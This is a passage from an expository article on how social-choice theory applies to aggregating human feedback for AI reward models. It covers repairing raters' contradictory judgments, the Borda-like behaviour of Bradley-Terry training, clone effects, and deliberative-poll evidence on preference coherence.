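| Withdraw the comparison | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Give up the rule | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| Correct the description | no, yes, no | yes, yes, no |

If rater 3 withdraws the comparison, the group accepts all three propositions and prefers Y. If rater 3 gives up the rule, the group accepts only p and prefers X. If rater 3 changes the description, the votes match the court's, and the group contradicts itself even though every member is now consistent.

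In a large group, one rater seldom has this much influence, but a repair policy can. In a group of 100 raters, 40 might vote like rater 1, 35 like rater 2 and 25 like rater 3. If a program makes all 25 contradictory raters withdraw the comparison, 65 raters accept "p and q" and Y wins. If it makes them all give up the rule, only 40 accept it and X wins. Mistakes in repairing individual raters' judgments might partly cancel out if they went in different directions, but a program that resolves every case the same way pushes all 25 votes in one direction.

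### Repairing before or after the vote

The developer could instead leave the 100 sets of verdicts alone and repair the group result. The nearest consistent set is then "yes, yes, yes", which disagrees with 95 individual verdicts, compared with 105 for "yes, no, no" and 175 for "no, yes, no". The last set disagrees with the most verdicts because it denies p, which all 100 raters accept. A program that repairs one rater at a time can't take that agreement into account without looking at the other raters' verdicts, and then it would be making the rater conform to them.

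Repairing the group result leaves each rater's record intact, but in this example it overrides the 60 of 100 raters who preferred X by selecting Y. Repairing individual records changes only the recorded opinions of the 25 contradictory raters. These changes are hard to justify if a program makes them in secret, but much easier to justify if the 25 see the conflict and choose for themselves how to resolve it. If a group of raters has the kind of authority Coyne describes, its members could also agree in advance on a rule for settling contradictions in the group result.

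Individual repair means solving many small problems, and asking the raters also takes up their time. It can't guarantee that the group's combined judgments will be consistent, so the developer may have to repair those too. The amount of computation group repair needs depends on the rule. Endriss and colleagues show that a computer can calculate a premise vote quickly in the usual case, where the premises are simple statements that don't constrain one another. They prove that the nearest-set rule is much harder to compute, since applying it may require solving a series of NP-complete problems. They also show how to write the problem as an integer program, a standard form for which specialized software exists.

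Raters can manipulate some of these procedures by lying. Under a premise vote, the court finds the defendant liable, which judge 2 thinks is wrong. If judge 2 falsely denies that there was a contract, only one judge still supports p, and the defendant is found not liable. Endriss and colleagues prove that determining whether such a lie can succeed is NP-complete in general, but they warn against relying on this for protection. In a case as small as the court's, a successful lie is easy to find.

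*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings out of 10. Two raters rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3, so honest ratings average 5. The third rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0. The median stays at 6, so using it instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

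Repairing each rater's verdicts separately gives raters no new way to cheat, because anyone who knows the repair rule could have submitted the repaired verdicts directly. But it does give new power to whoever chooses the repair. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse the ability to "correct" feedback to remove opinions they find inconvenient. In the group of 100, a developer who wanted X to win could make every contradictory rater give up the rule and present this as data cleaning. A developer could gain similar power over a group repair by choosing the premises or the tie-breaking rule after seeing the votes. Publishing the whole procedure before collecting votes would make both kinds of abuse harder.

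### What reward models do with pooled labels

To repair each rater's judgments separately, a developer has to know who made each one. Standard reward model training fits one set of scores to everyone's labels, regardless of who gave them. Each rater also often contributes too few judgments to reveal a contradiction. The conflict in the running example appears only if the same person supplied the rule, the description and the comparison.

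Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to keep raters' judgments separate for longer. In one, several raters rank the same answers, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model is trained on them. In the other, a model learns to predict each rater's scores from facts about that rater, and the developer combines the predicted scores of a representative sample of the public. They don't discuss hidden contradictions, but both designs would let a developer find and resolve contradictions in one rater's judgments before combining them with those of other raters. They also sketch a system in which raters justify their rankings with principles from a fixed list. The AI system learns to score answers on each principle and separately learns how to combine the scores. This is close to a premise vote, except that the system learns how much each premise counts.

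When developers pool the labels, they are using a voting rule, though they may not realize it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores if the data cover every pair and each answer can have any score. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

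An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the rule for combining rankings matters. Of 23 people who rank three options from best to worst, four choose the order A, B, C; four choose A, C, B; nine choose B, C, A; four choose C, A, B; and two choose C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 people), B to C (13) and C to A (15). The table shows the results of three methods that developers could use to combine these rankings.

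| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training on all labels | C first, then B, then A |
| Bradley-Terry training on each pair's majority verdict | three-way tie |
| A mix of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

Ordinary training ranks C first, but the mix uses C least. The tie arises because each option wins one majority contest and loses one. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce labels to majority verdicts before training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the choice of a training loss as the choice of a voting rule, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

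All 23 people gave consistent rankings, so a cycle in pooled labels is no evidence that any rater has a hidden contradiction. Pooling can also hide a rater's contradiction. If one rater has circular preferences and four others rank A above B above C, the majority's preferences are consistent. A developer who wants to find hidden contradictions must search each rater's judgments separately.

Borda scores also depend on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, and the developer adds a near-copy of Y that everyone ranks just below the original. Y now wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of those with the copy, for an average of 70%. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each, so the reward model places Y above X although nobody's opinion of the two has changed. This can happen in practice because language models often produce several versions of the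 same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

In this idealized setting, if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer always gets the higher score. A real reward model can break this rule because it calculates all its scores from the same limited set of parameters. Researchers first proved this in 2024 for models that add up weighted features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to some small neural networks. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the raters, so an answer can be worse by every principle and still get a higher reward.

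They explain the cause with a single voter and three answers. In the running example, the voter would be a rater who cares far more about warnings than about clarity. Answer A is far clearer than the others. Answer C has a slightly better warning than B but is slightly less clear, and the rater prefers C to B. If the total size of the model's weights is limited, training puts almost all the weight on clarity, because clarity separates A from both of the others. The model then ranks B above C. The rater is consistent, so repairing the data would not have prevented the error. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights in the same way, even without an explicit cap.

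Hollender and Kraiczy prove that models that add up weighted features rank one option above another whenever all the raters prefer it, if the options compared in the training data differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts. Real data won't meet that condition exactly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimous preferences by choosing comparisons that come closer to meeting it. They can also check for violations after training by scoring the pairs on which all the raters agreed.

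### Whether group discussion helps

Outside the courts, people seldom combine their judgments by formula. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) observes that they seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus, though not necessarily by fair and democratic means. A developer could likewise have raters discuss their judgments before collecting their final labels.

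*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence that discussion makes group preferences more coherent. The study used nine Deliberative Polls, in which organizers interview a random sample of people, invite them to spend a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts, and then ask them the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity and whether Australia should become a republic.

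The researchers measured how close each group came to single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit along one line so that everyone likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite in either direction. Coal, natural gas and wind, for example, run from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal third fits this line, while someone who ranks gas last does not. If an odd number of people all fit the same line, their majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The table gives the largest share of participants who fitted any one line, averaged over issues.

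| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Discussion helped with issues that people had thought little about but made almost no difference to those already in the news. The gain averaged 0.147 among participants who knew most at the end and 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to it. Agreement on the best option rose for only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so participants did not simply come to agree. The option that beat every other by majority changed in eight cases, so discussion affected the outcome as well as the structure of opinion.

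These findings are about contradictions between majority verdicts. Participants gave their preferences as rankings, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the polls could not have detected a contradiction in one person's preferences before or after the discussion.

List and Pettit describe a similar condition for linked judgments like p and q. A group meets it if its members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the majority's judgments are consistent if that person's are. But the three raters with one hidden contradiction already meet this condition if they stand in the order rater 1, rater 3, rater 2. In that order, their verdicts are yes, yes, yes on p; yes, yes, no on q; and yes, no, no on "p and q".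 Rater 3 is in the middle, so the majority adopts rater 3's contradiction.

Discussion would have to do more than align these raters. Someone would also have to point out to rater 3 that the description and the rule together favor Y. Rater 1, who accepts both and prefers Y, might well point this out, while rater 2 might persuade rater 3 to give up the rule. Researchers could find out how often this happens by privately recording each rater's judgments on the rule, the description and the comparison before and after a discussion. They should count contradictions in individual raters' judgments separately from those in the majority verdicts.
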